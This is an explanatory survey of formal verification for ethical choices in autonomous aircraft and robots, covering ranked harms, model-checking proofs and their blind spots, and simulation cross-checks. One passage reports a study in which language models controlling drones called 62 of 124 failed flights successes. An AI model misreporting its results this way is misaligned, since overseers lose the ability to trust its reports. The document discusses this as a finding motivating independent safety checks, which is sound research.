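Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper describes a fault of their own that was much harder to see than reversed numbers, which a careful reader could spot. They had helped to build a smart-home program that could switch on the lights and start an evacuation, and they considered the case of a fire in the dark. The program used the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Two of its conditions are that the good must outweigh the bad overall and that no bad consequence may be the means to a good one.

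The designers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, to represent the electricity used. The total was 9, so the good clearly outweighed the bad. But the residents needed the lights on to see their way out. The program ruled out the evacuation because having the lights on was a bad consequence and also the means to a good one.

The paper's simplified model appears to break another condition, that no intended consequence may have a negative value, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on. Dennis and Fisher don't mention this, which supports their point that such problems are easy to miss.

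They argued that a system is not correct by construction just because its values are written out explicitly and the people affected have approved them. In the smart home, every line of the model was reasonable. Safety matters a great deal, electricity costs a little, and people need light to find their way out. Most residents would have approved it. The fault appeared only when the program combined those lines with its method of reasoning, and the people who built the program had not foreseen it. They also could not agree on a repair, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a by-product of the lights being on, so that the cost is no longer a link in the chain.

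An aircraft with a strict ranking couldn't fail in quite this way, because a harm at the lowest rank never rules out an option that is better at the highest rank. But a ranking can also have consequences that the people who approved it didn't foresee. In the brake-failure text, hitting a manned aircraft is worse than hitting people on the ground, so an aircraft that could not turn left would steer into twenty people to avoid a single-seater. Somebody picturing an airliner and one member of staff may think the ranking is right without foreseeing this.

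Automatic checks can find some of these problems. Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot with a rule to call the emergency services within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never call for the people who most need it. A checking tool found the fault by comparing the rules with a list of things the robot had to remain able to do. Such a tool can find a fault like this only if someone has put the right case on the list.

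### Scenarios with agreed answers

Dennis and Fisher propose choosing situations in which people do agree on the right answer and checking that the program gives it. The smart home, for example, had to evacuate in every fire, day or night and whatever else was true. A daytime demonstration alone would have missed the fault, because residents can see without the lights in daylight and the chain that blocked the evacuation disappears.

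For the aircraft, they used the three sites from the low-fuel landing plus the empty field. They had a model checker try every combination of the four and checked, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. Of the 15 combinations with at least one site, the aircraft should choose the empty field in the eight that include it, the field with people only when it is the sole site, and the road or the power lines in the other six. A program that ranked the sites in reverse would fail when it had to choose between the road and the field with people.

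This is a good test, but it covers only part of the ranking. The four sites involve harm to people and property, so the program could rank animals and the aircraft itself anywhere and still pass. The brake-failure scenario has a similar gap. If somebody swapped the ranks of the aircraft and the runway lights, the aircraft would still turn left.

A more thorough approach is to write a scenario for each pair of neighbouring concerns in the ranking, in which one option violates only the first concern and the other violates only the second. For five concerns with different ranks, four scenarios are enough to establish the order, assuming the program applies one consistent ranking. Other scenarios should compare one serious violation with several minor ones, and repeat the same choice under different conditions, such as darkness or another phase of flight.

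The definitions of the concerns need testing too. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving cars, that a rule about keeping clear of other vehicles can measure either the worst moment of a journey or the total over the whole journey, and that this can change which route is preferred. Similarly, an aircraft might have to choose between dipping to 100 feet for a few seconds and flying at 450 feet for ten minutes. The Liverpool prototype treats these as equal because it records only that each breaks the 500-foot rule, but a panel of pilots might well consider one worse than the other.

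The 2013 scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. This was adequate for a prototype but would be too narrow a basis for certification. Chang and colleagues combined a small set of scenarios, chosen to represent many driving contexts, with near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports. Aviation has plenty of accident and incident reports that could be used in the same way.

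*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes Anderson and colleagues' "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. For an aircraft, the panel supplying the answers should include pilots and some people who live under flight paths. It should settle each answer before seeing what the program does, and the regulator should withhold some scenarios so that the applicant can't tune the ranking to fit them. Some systems learn their principles from such answers. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey describes one, GenEth, which learned from ethicists' judgements of particular cases. An applicant that set its ranking this way would need new scenarios for the test, because agreement with the original ones would prove very little.

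Scenario tests do not help with real dilemmas, because there is no agreed answer to compare with, but the regulator can still record which answers it would accept and fail the aircraft only for choosing any other. The tests also give the program correct labels, so they can't show that the planner would have noticed the people in the field. They also leave out situations the panel did not imagine. For example, the smart home's designers might never have written a night-time test if they had thought of the lights as a minor detail.

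The scenarios should be rerun after any later change to the ranking. Dennis and Fisher suggest this for systems that learn their users' values while in service, which could recheck themselves against standard scenarios and flag anything unusual. The precaution is just as useful when an engineer edits one number in a software update.

### When two contexts overlap

The prototype assumes that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that its designers know all the contexts in advance. Neither assumption is safe in an emergency. For example, an aircraft that is short of fuel and looking for somewhere to land may also meet another aircraft head-on.

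In their 2013 paper, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Suppose that in one context concern A ranks below concern B, and in an overlapping context A ranks below concern C. Neither ranking shows whether B is worse than C, so the program can't choose between an option that violates B and one that violates C.

Merging the lists by number fails, as the paper's own scenarios show. In the low-fuel list, damaging critical infrastructure has rank 4. In the list for avoiding an oncoming aircraft, a collision with that aircraft also has rank 4, because it is the worst harm on a shorter list. Suppose the aircraft can either continue to a runway, risking only a collision, or land on the empty road. The two options tie at rank 4, but landing on the road also breaks the 500-foot rule at rank 2, so the aircraft continues to the runway and risks the collision.

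A consistency check might not catch this. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes a system in which two contexts that can apply together must give the same value to anything that both of them value. The two aircraft lists would pass an equivalent test on their ranks, because the concerns they share have the same rank in both: the 500-foot rule is at rank 2 and collisions with objects on the ground are at rank 3. The problem is between concerns that appear on only one list.

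The context can also change while the aircraft is carrying out a plan. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example from patient monitoring, in which a new consent setting forbids outdoor tracking that is already under way. Stopping would defeat the purpose of the monitoring and continuing would violate the new setting, so the controller gets stuck. An aircraft must not get stuck, so its rule has to produce a choice even when every option is unacceptable under both lists.

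The safest solution is a single ranking of all the concerns in any contexts that can occur together. This is tedious but feasible, since an aircraft with eight contexts has 28 pairs to consider, and some, such as taxiing and cruising, can be ruled out immediately because they cannot occur together. Censi and colleagues leave some pairs of rules unranked, such as keeping in lane and keeping clear of an obstacle, to give manufacturers freedom over details. That is reasonable for low-ranked rules, but an unranked pair near the top could leave the choice between two groups of people to something as arbitrary as which option the planner listed first.

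Contexts that nobody anticipated are harder to handle. The 2013 paper proposes that software representing each place could receive an arriving aircraft's general concerns and send back the concrete ones that apply there. A large airport could run such a service, but an aircraft in trouble is more likely to need it somewhere that could not, such as a farmer's field. The applicant therefore has to supply a default list of concrete concerns, cautious enough to use anywhere, and the panel's scenarios should include places that the other lists don't cover.

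## Proving that the decision program follows the order

A panel's scenarios cover only the choices that someone thought to include, and a programming error could make the aircraft depart from an agreed ranking in a choice they left out. The Liverpool researchers therefore wrote their decision program in a form that a model checker could search exhaustively, and proved that the program obeys a version of the 2013 rule.

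### How Ethan chooses

Dennis and colleagues wrote the prototype in Ethan, a language they created by extending Gwendolen, an older language for programming rational agents. An Ethan program starts with beliefs and goals, a ranked list of concerns for each phase of flight, and a library of ordinary plans that the programmer wrote in advance. One plan applies when the aircraft has to avoid a collision but has no route for doing so. Its steps are to request a route that turns right, fly it, and wait to see whether it worked.

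The program runs in a loop. On each pass it carries out a step of its current plan, reads the sensors and updates its beliefs. When a goal needs a plan, the program looks for an ordinary plan whose conditions hold and that it has not yet tried for that goal. The researchers assume that engineers have already verified these plans against the Rules of the Air.

If no ordinary plan is left, the program sends its goal and the relevant concerns to an external planner. The planner returns labelled options, and the program takes the least bad one. If that option doesn't achieve the goal, the program discards it and takes the least bad of the rest.

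The researchers considered sending the ranking to the planner as well and having the planner return only the best option, but decided against this to keep the ranking private. Their design also suits certification, since one small program does all the comparing of harms and a model checker can search it.

### The erratic intruder

In the verified scenario, an unmanned aircraft is cruising through civil airspace when another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the program requests a route to the right and flies it. The other pilot, who may be malicious or just badly trained, does not take the expected evasive action, and the sensor still reports an aircraft ahead. The program's only ordinary plan is to turn right, which it has already tried, so it calls the planner, which returns three options.

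| Option | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the turn-right rule | 2 |
| Return to base | Colliding with an aircraft | 4 |
| Emergency landing | Breaking the 500-foot rule, hitting objects on the ground, colliding with an aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

The program turns the aircraft left, because breaking the turn-right rule is much less serious than a collision. The intruder matches that turn too. The remaining options, landing and returning to base, both risk a collision, but landing would also break rules at ranks 3 and 2, so the aircraft returns to base, and this works.

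### The verified properties

The researchers used a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder, which runs the program itself through every sequence of events the environment model allows. As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out, this method checks the code the agent will run in operation, and it does not slow the agent down because engineers do the checking beforehand.

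In the environment model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, and each of the planner's options could succeed or fail. The search therefore covered every order in which the program might try them. Write φ₁ for the turn-right rule, φ₂ for the 500-foot rule, φ₃ for not hitting objects on the ground and φ₄ for not colliding with an aircraft. The researchers proved four properties:

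□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The box again means "at every moment from now on", and B means "the program believes". The belief concern(φ) is that the chosen option violates φ, and others_violate(L) is that every untried option violates at least one concern in the list L. The third property means that whenever the program believes its chosen option risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every untried option risks either that or a collision with an aircraft. Together, the four properties mean that whenever the program believes its chosen option violates a concern, it also believes that every untried option violates one at least as serious, which is the 2013 rule applied to the program's beliefs.

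Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory and explored 54 states. That is fast enough for an applicant to repeat the check after every change to the software, although the researchers left open how the method would scale to larger programs.

The second property is slightly stricter than the ranking. The turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule share rank 2, so the ranking allows the program to break either, but the list for φ₂ leaves out φ₁. A program that broke the 500-foot rule when it could have broken the turn-right rule would follow the ranking but fail the property. This makes no difference here, because only the emergency landing breaks the 500-foot rule, and it also involves worse violations.

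### What a faulty program could still pass

The belief others_violate(L) holds whenever the program cannot find an untried option that avoids everything in L, so it holds automatically when there are no untried options. An aircraft whose planner returned only one landing site would therefore always pass. The paper does not mention this, but it follows from the rules in its printed code.

The trivial case also weakens the result for the intruder scenario. Only the emergency landing violates φ₂ or φ₃, and the program tries it last, after the other two options have failed. The second and third properties therefore hold only because no option remains to compare with the landing.

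The properties also do not test the tie-break. Suppose a faulty version of the program made the emergency landing before trying to return to base. All four properties would still hold, because returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, which is on all four lists. The properties cover only the worst concern on each side, and the two options are equal in that respect. For the same reason, properties of this form would hold even if an aircraft short of fuel landed under the power lines when it could have used the empty road. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties can establish that the program always chooses the most ethical option. In this scenario, one such property would be that the program never chooses the emergency landing before trying to return to base.

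A program that never chose anything would also pass, since each property only restricts the choices the program makes. An applicant can find such gaps by running the same checks on deliberately faulty programs, such as ones that reverse the ranking, ignore the tie-break or do nothing. If a faulty program passes, the properties need strengthening.

The other limitations concern what the researchers checked. For each scenario, they wrote a stand-in for the planner that returned a fixed set of options with fixed labels, so the 2013 proof covers only those three options. The model checker's language could not refer to ethical concerns, so they also had to make the program store extra beliefs about which options were available, which it had tried and which concerns its choice violated. They called this undesirable because beliefs added only for verification could affect how the program runs. The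 applicant has to either show that these beliefs are harmless in flight or remove them, in which case the proof is about a slightly different program from the one on the aircraft.

### Every combination of labels

The 2016 version removed the dependence on fixed labels. Dennis and Slavkovik explain in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018) that the researchers replaced the emergency planner with a random component that could label each option with any combination of concerns, and the model checker went through them all. Five concerns allow 32 sets of labels for each option, so three options would give 32,768 combinations. Dennis describes this in her slides as one of three ways to branch the search. The other two were to vary which landing sites were available, as in the scenario test described earlier, and which options succeeded, as with the intruder.

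This result is much stronger because it doesn't depend on how the planner behaves. A manufacturer could replace the planner and keep the proof, provided the new planner used the same concerns and returned no more options than the model checker had covered.

Dennis and colleagues added "to the best of its beliefs" to their claim because the combinations of beliefs include false ones, such as one in which a crowded field has no label for people. When the program lands in that field, the property still holds because the program did not believe anyone was there.

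The qualification about beliefs is easy to leave out. The 2013 paper concludes that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices", and *Formal Raising* summarises the later work as establishing that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a given policy, but neither sentence mentions beliefs. A regulator should insist that the applicant's documents include the qualification, because someone who read only the short version might think that the proof covered the planner and sensors.

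### Governors that predict outcomes

Ethan compares harms inside the decision program. Another approach is to leave the existing controller unchanged and add a separate component, often called a governor, that checks its choices. Arkin's governor vetoes prohibited actions. Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a "consequence engine", which simulates each action before the robot takes it and allows only those with the least bad predicted results. They tested it on a small robot that tried to divert other robots, standing in for people, from a hole. It succeeded every time when one of them was in danger, but when two were, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

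In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote this engine so that they could verify it, replacing its weighted sum. The new version first keeps the actions that are best for people, then chooses among those based on the robot's own safety. They checked the engine on its own with four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person or the robot falling into the hole, and a person or the robot being in a collision. This gives 65,536 cases. They proved, for example, that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a person in the hole, it predicts the same outcome for the other three actions. The property has the same form as Ethan's, but it can't hold trivially, because there are always three other actions to compare.

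They also tested the engine in a simple simulation, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two people. One person never fell into the hole, but the other did with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its target. From there the hole lay between the robot and the second person. The grid was too crude for the figure to predict much about real robots, but an aircraft could easily fail for the same reason. The engine simulated only one action at a time, so it could not reject a move for leaving only bad actions afterwards. A proof that each choice is the least bad one available at the time does not rule out such moves.

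Bremner, Dennis and colleagues developed the approach further on humanoid robots in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They argued that a governor that can only veto actions is not enough, because the controller may never propose the safe one. Their ethical layer therefore has its own planner. If every proposed action would let a person get too close to danger, this planner adds points where the robot could step into the person's path. The layer simulates all the options and compares them using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which the researchers chose as a familiar ethical code for testing, not as a serious proposal.

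The cost of proof rose steeply when they went from two options to three.

| What was checked | Options | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan with fixed labels | 3 | 54 | 21–25 seconds |
| Robot's ethical layer | 2 | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Robot's ethical layer, with added assumptions | 3 | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

The layer compares options in pairs. On each of its three main measures, the first option can be better, worse or about the same, which makes 27 possible results for a pair. Three options form three pairs, which gives 19,683 combinations even before the tie-breaking rules are included. The researchers stopped their first attempt at a proof for three options after a week. They completed it only by assuming that the comparisons were consistent, so that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. That assumption is reasonable for distances,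 and they gave informal proofs of it, but an applicant has to support it as an additional claim.

Bremner and colleagues considered three options sufficient because their planner generates three. In some of their experiments, however, the layer also compared the two objects that the controller had proposed, which made five. A program that handles three options correctly would probably handle five, but the model checker did not show this, and an aircraft might have a dozen fields in range. For a rule as simple as a ranking, a deductive proof is probably a better tool than a longer search, because it derives the result from the program's logic and can cover any number of options.

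They also tested whether the robot always selects an option, a property that a program that does nothing would lack. At first the check failed almost immediately because the unrestricted inputs included circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, for which the program selected nothing. With the consistency assumption, the property held. Ethan's ranking can't be circular because it compares counts of violations, but a ranking assembled from overlapping lists might be. An aircraft that selects nothing continues as before, possibly towards the other aircraft.

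Neither project verified everything a regulator would want. Bremner and colleagues criticised the Ethan work for verifying a hypothetical system in a purpose-built language. Their own system controlled a real robot through Python, which many roboticists use. But they checked a model that their software extracted from the Python code rather than the running code, and they recommended building a model checker that works on Python directly.

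### When a neural network chooses

All these proofs rely on a program that stores its reasons explicitly. Much recent work instead uses a learned policy, typically a neural network trained to turn a situation into an action, which has no list of concerns to inspect. According to Dennis and Fisher, engineers can use the existing methods to verify a system that learns its rules from data but stores them as explicit statements. If the learning produces only a network, they say, formal verification may be beyond current capabilities, and engineers have to rely more on testing.

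Some properties of networks can be proved. The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of ACAS Xu networks, but the computation required grew exponentially with the size of the network. A later comparison of verification methods found none that was both complete and able to scale. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. It puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons and notes that the verifier needs full access to the network's weights, which a supplier may not want to share.

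Christensen and colleagues check their collision-avoidance network on every entry in a table instead of proving general properties of it. The table, calculated in advance, gives the best advice for each combination of distance, angle and other variables. In the horizontal system, the advice is "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Such tables are too big for current avionics. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB, and a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. The researchers therefore train a network to reproduce the table, run it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a small supplementary table that the aircraft consults first. In their best designs, the network gets at least 97 per cent of entries right, and with the supplement the system matches the original table at every point.

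The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and a real encounter will nearly always fall between them. An earlier version divided the space of situations into 304,000 boxes and checked the network across each entire box. This covered the gaps, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

In principle, an applicant could treat the order of harms in the same way. A learned policy that chose among three labelled options would have only 32,768 possible combinations of labels as input, so engineers could compare its output with the correct answer for each one. But the explicit program already gives the correct answer for all of them, so there would be little reason to train a network. A learned policy is more attractive for choosing a landing site directly from camera images, but that task has no table of correct answers.

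Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, worked from the physics of motion and did not need a table. They modelled a highway car with a neural controller and proved that it avoids collisions with the cars ahead and behind in a single lane, however long the trip lasts and even if its reaction time and braking force vary. They also found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator they had been given, and many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment. The guarantee is impressive, but it does not rank the options when every one of them risks some harm, which is when the 2013 rule matters most.

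### When a language model chooses

Language models are even harder to verify, partly because the same request can produce different commands at different times. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, had language models fly drones in more than a thousand simulated flights and some real ones. They argue that the model should be an "untrusted commander" and safety should come from ordinary code that checks each command before it reaches the aircraft.

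In the study, the models reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. The Ethan proofs depend on beliefs that engineers can read from the program's memory, and a language model's account of what has happened cannot replace those beliefs. When told to hold position for about ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. If the rule requires the aircraft to compare its options at fixed intervals, ordinary code will therefore have to start each comparison.

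Other researchers verify each plan a language model writes, but not the model itself. In *As You Wish* (2026), which plans missions for farm robots, a second language model writes the logical formulas for the formal check. The check can catch a plan that breaks a formula, but if the second model leaves out the concern about people, a plan that endangers them will pass. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes a filter that rejects missions a small quadcopter could not carry out but does not rank the rest. *VASO* (2026) scored 400 plans for ground robots and drones against a set of safety specifications. The scores show how often the sampled plans complied, which is useful evidence but does not prove that the next plan will comply.

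These methods test a plan against fixed requirements, whereas the 2013 rule requires comparing it with the alternatives. The most promising approach is therefore to have a learned system propose options and an explicit program choose between them. Dennis and Slavkovik describe Ethan similarly, as a way to handle emergencies in which the aircraft may need planning or learning techniques that are hard to analyse in advance. Since the 2016 proof covers every combination of labels, it would hold whether the options came from a route planner or a language model. But the proof does not check whether the labels are correct, so it would still hold if the language model labelled a crowded field as empty. The labels should therefore come from a separate component that engineers can test.

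## Checking the proof against simulated flight

The proofs about harmful choices cover what the decision program does with the messages it receives. They contain no distances or speeds, so they can't show that an aircraft carrying out those choices would avoid a collision. A flight simulator can help check this, and it can also expose mistakes in the environment model behind a proof.

A 2014 study by Webster and colleagues used both methods on one virtual aircraft, VEC123, named after the University of Liverpool's Virtual Engineering Centre. They wrote the aircraft's decision program, the Executive, in Gwendolen, the language that Ethan extends. The Executive takes the aircraft through eleven phases of flight, from waiting at the airport ramp to taxiing in at the destination. It polls seven subsystems in turn, including the air traffic control radio, the fuel sensor and the route planner.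 Polling stops the subsystems from flooding the Executive with messages and reduces the number of states the model checker has to search.

### Turning pilots' rules into formulas

The researchers checked 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship. None is about choosing between dangerous options.

One rule requires an aircraft's commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. The researchers translated it as

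□(B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

where the diamond means "now or at some later moment". Whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it must eventually believe that it has switched to the emergency-avoidance phase. Webster and colleagues justify this by saying that the Executive can do nothing else about a collision. Once it has changed phase, the planner calculates a route around the intruder and flight control flies it.

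That is true of VEC123, but it ties the rule to whatever the design provides. Certifying an aircraft that could also descend or warn the other pilot by radio would require more proof than certifying one that could only turn. The original rule has the opposite effect, because a commander with more measures available has to use them.

The formula also sets no deadline, so a program that changed phase too late to avoid the collision could still satisfy it. Webster and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a rule that an aircraft must clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing. They suggest using model checkers that can handle time limits, such as a requirement that something happen within five seconds.

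The same formula also stands for two other rules, one of which says that aircraft meeting head-on must turn right. The right turn does not appear in it and depends entirely on the planner. In their earlier work on three Rules of the Air, Webster and colleagues had kept it:

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

They then changed the program so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over following the route. The aircraft began to turn right, away from the other aircraft, and then turned left to correct its heading. The model checker caught this fault when it checked this formula. The later formula could miss a similar fault because it requires only that the phase change.

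Keeping the direction in the formula has a drawback too. When the researchers let the aircraft turn left if the other pilot was visibly starting to turn left, they had to replace the formula with three, one for an intruder that intends to go right, one for an intruder that intends to go left, and one for an intruder that has not shown its intention. The extra formulas seem acceptable, since keeping the direction lets them describe what the aircraft does.

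An example from the airmanship interviews is that a commander must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control. The translation is

□◇ B polled(atc)

which means that however long the flight has lasted, the Executive will poll the radio again. One poll at the start would not be enough, because the program periodically deletes its record of polling. This is a fair translation of listening. But paying attention also means acting on what one hears, and the formula would hold for a program that polled the radio and ignored every instruction.

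The researchers did better with notices of closed airspace, for which they wrote two formulas. The weaker one requires only that the Executive eventually believes it has diverted. Under the stronger one, the Executive must send the details of the notice to the planner, receive a new route and order the aircraft to fly it. A regulator should ask for something like the stronger version wherever a rule requires a response.

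One of the airmanship properties would conflict with the 2013 rule. The property requires the Executive to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues call this relatively strict and say it may be preferable to let the program give up. An aircraft that is short of fuel and choosing between a road and a field with power lines should give up its mission, so an applicant that wanted both properties would have to add an exception.

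People who don't read logic can still help find such problems. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas back into ordinary language so that these readers can compare the translation with the original requirement. A pilot would then read that the program "will at some point switch to emergency avoidance" after detecting an intruder, and would probably ask how soon and in which direction.

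### Messages, or positions and speeds

The simpler of the two environment models consists only of messages. A stand-in for the sensor can report at any time that an aircraft is approaching head-on or that the danger has passed. Stand-ins for navigation and air traffic control can also send their messages at any time. The model does not simulate other aircraft or track positions. To build it, engineers only need to know which messages the components can exchange.

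Because the messages can arrive in any order, the search covers sequences of events that nobody would think to test. But the search can't check a rule that depends on distance, such as keeping at least 500 feet away. That rule was written for low flying, and Webster and colleagues also applied it to the distance between aircraft. With messages alone, they could prove only that an alert about the 500-foot limit leads to emergency avoidance. The proof assumes that the alert comes early enough and that the manoeuvre works.

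They therefore built a second model that gives both aircraft a latitude, longitude, speed and heading. They based it on an encounter they had recorded in a flight simulator that reproduces the aircraft's dynamics in detail. VEC123 is cruising in a straight line when an intruder flies directly towards it without changing course. When the intruder is 20,000 feet away, the sensor reports it and the Executive switches to emergency avoidance. VEC123 turns about 10.6 degrees to the right, and turns back once the intruder is out of range.

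The researchers made several simplifications. Both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and the sensor reports any aircraft within range, even one that is not on a collision course. The researchers also cut the Executive down to the plans it needed for this manoeuvre, so the 500-foot result applies to a smaller program than the one that flew complete missions.

### The 500-foot test

The property for this test was

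□¬B separationUnsafe

The environment model gives the Executive the belief "separationUnsafe" only when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, so the formula holds if they never get that close.

With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, nothing in the model could vary, so the model checker followed a single path. Webster and colleagues concede that this looks much like an ordinary test, although the checker examines the property at every step. They then had it try every range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held in all 1,001 encounters.

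The researchers also compared the closest approach in the model with the closest approach in the flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet.

| Version of the encounter | Closest approach | Excess over simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model with instant turns | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Environment model with gradual turns | 929 feet | 109 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | – |

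In the original model, the aircraft changed heading instantly. In the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so a turn of 10.6 degrees took almost 13 seconds, while the intruder kept approaching. Adding this turn rate to the model removed about two-thirds of the difference between the model and the simulator. Webster and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they did not model. When they repeated the check with the corrected model, the property still held at every sensor range.

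Both versions of the model err on the dangerous side because they put the aircraft further apart than the simulator does. Whether this matters depends on how close the result is to the limit. In *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues also report that, with instant turns, the closest approach at the shortest sensor range was 944 feet, 185 feet less than at the longest range. If the closest approach in the simulator also fell by 185 feet, it would be about 635 feet, which is still legal. But if the rule had required 700 feet, the aircraft would have broken it in the simulator even though the original model proved that it complied.

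The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers took the turn rate from the same simulated encounter they used for the comparison. Correcting the model was bound to bring it closer to that encounter. A fairer test would use an encounter that played no part in the correction, such as an intruder approaching from the side. Both versions also used the same simple sensor, which the researchers assumed was always accurate, so their agreement can't show that a real sensor would behave that way. The researchers didn't compare the simulator with a real aircraft, because VEC123 existed only in the simulator.

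Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, later added physical experiments to the comparison, using a robot that hands objects to a person. They point out that when two methods disagree, the mistake may be in the system, the model of it or the translation of the requirement. They revised these until all three methods agreed. An applicant that works this way should record each disagreement and the changes it led to, because a regulator who sees only the final agreement can't tell whether the engineers corrected the model or just adjusted it until it fitted.

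### Why a more detailed model can cover fewer cases

Webster and colleagues explain why the model with positions does not replace the one with messages. If a sensor reports only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on, a model checker that tries both possibilities at every moment covers every input the Executive could receive from that sensor. In a model with positions, the sensor's reports depend on the courses of the simulated aircraft. If those courses never bring the aircraft head-on, the sensor never sends the alert, and the checker never examines the Executive's response to it.

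The intruder in the 500-foot test always holds its course, so the test doesn't cover an erratic pilot who matches the unmanned aircraft's every turn, as in the scenario the researchers used for Ethan. The message-only model allows the alert to return at any time, and a returning alert is all the Executive would notice of such a pilot.

One remedy is to vary more details, such as the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, which Webster and colleagues mention. But the number of cases grows quickly. Combining 1,001 sensor ranges, 100 speeds and 360 headings would give about 36 million encounters, and checking them at one second each would take more than a year.

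The other, more practical suggestion is to use several environment models with different amounts of detail. An applicant could use a model containing only messages to prove that the program responds correctly to every alert, and a model with positions and speeds to show that the response keeps the aircraft far enough away in a chosen range of encounters. Neither result would make up for a gap in the other, so the applicant has to state which model each rule depends on.

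### An old fuel reading

The model checker also found a fault that the simulated flights had not revealed. One of the 23 properties requires the Executive to eventually delete any belief about how much fuel it has. Otherwise, an old reading could remain in memory next to a new one, and the Executive might approve a route using the wrong figure.

The property failed. After 5 minutes 41 seconds, the checker stopped with a path that ended after landing, with the aircraft back at the ramp at Sumburgh airport in Shetland and still holding a belief that it had 200 litres of fuel. The researchers read the program and found that it received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted one at only two. The missing deletion was at the start, when the aircraft was planning its taxi route. After they added it, the checker found no errors, but it took nearly two hours to search 365 states.

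Simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the researchers always gave VEC123 enough fuel that it made no difference which reading the Executive used. The fault would have mattered only when fuel was short, which is when the 2013 rule is likely to apply. Since fuel only goes down in flight, an old reading would be too high. In the low-fuel landing, the aircraft might have set off for a safe field that it could no longer reach, and come down somewhere worse than the road.

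This is a strong argument for using a model checker as well as a simulator, although somebody still had to think of the property. A pilot would not mention it unprompted, because people don't usually keep two fuel readings in mind and pick one at random. Webster and colleagues say something similar about the property that the aircraft should stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete. Requirements too obvious to state for a person have to be written down for a program, and interviewing pilots is a poor way to collect them.

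### NASA's ICAROUS

VEC123 was built for research, so it is useful to know whether the method finds faults in software developed for other reasons. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Humphrey and Muñoz applied model checking to ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for autonomous unmanned aircraft. ICAROUS has separate modules for tasks such as watching traffic and planning routes. Its decision module, Cognition, runs a different routine for each situation, and when several routines apply, it runs the one with the highest priority.

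The developers already knew that the routine that starts the flight plan failed to run by itself after take-off, so they had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz modeled Cognition, the guidance module, and the simulation software that drives both, and checked the model with the widely used model checker Spin.

The model needed three corrections. At first, no routine ran after take-off, because the model never recorded that the aircraft had entered the flight phase. After the first correction, the flight-plan routine ran but kept restarting and setting the plan again. Once the repetition was fixed, Spin showed that when landing interrupted the routine, Cognition skipped the steps that should have closed it down. The final version satisfied all the properties checked.

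Humphrey and Muñoz then made the same changes in an experimental version of the software, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. These tests check that the modules work together. The failed test was one of nine involving the traffic monitor, which they had left out of their model. The proof was correct about the modules in the model, but the repair had apparently interfered with one outside it. After proving any repair correct on part of a system, an applicant should therefore rerun its tests on the whole system.

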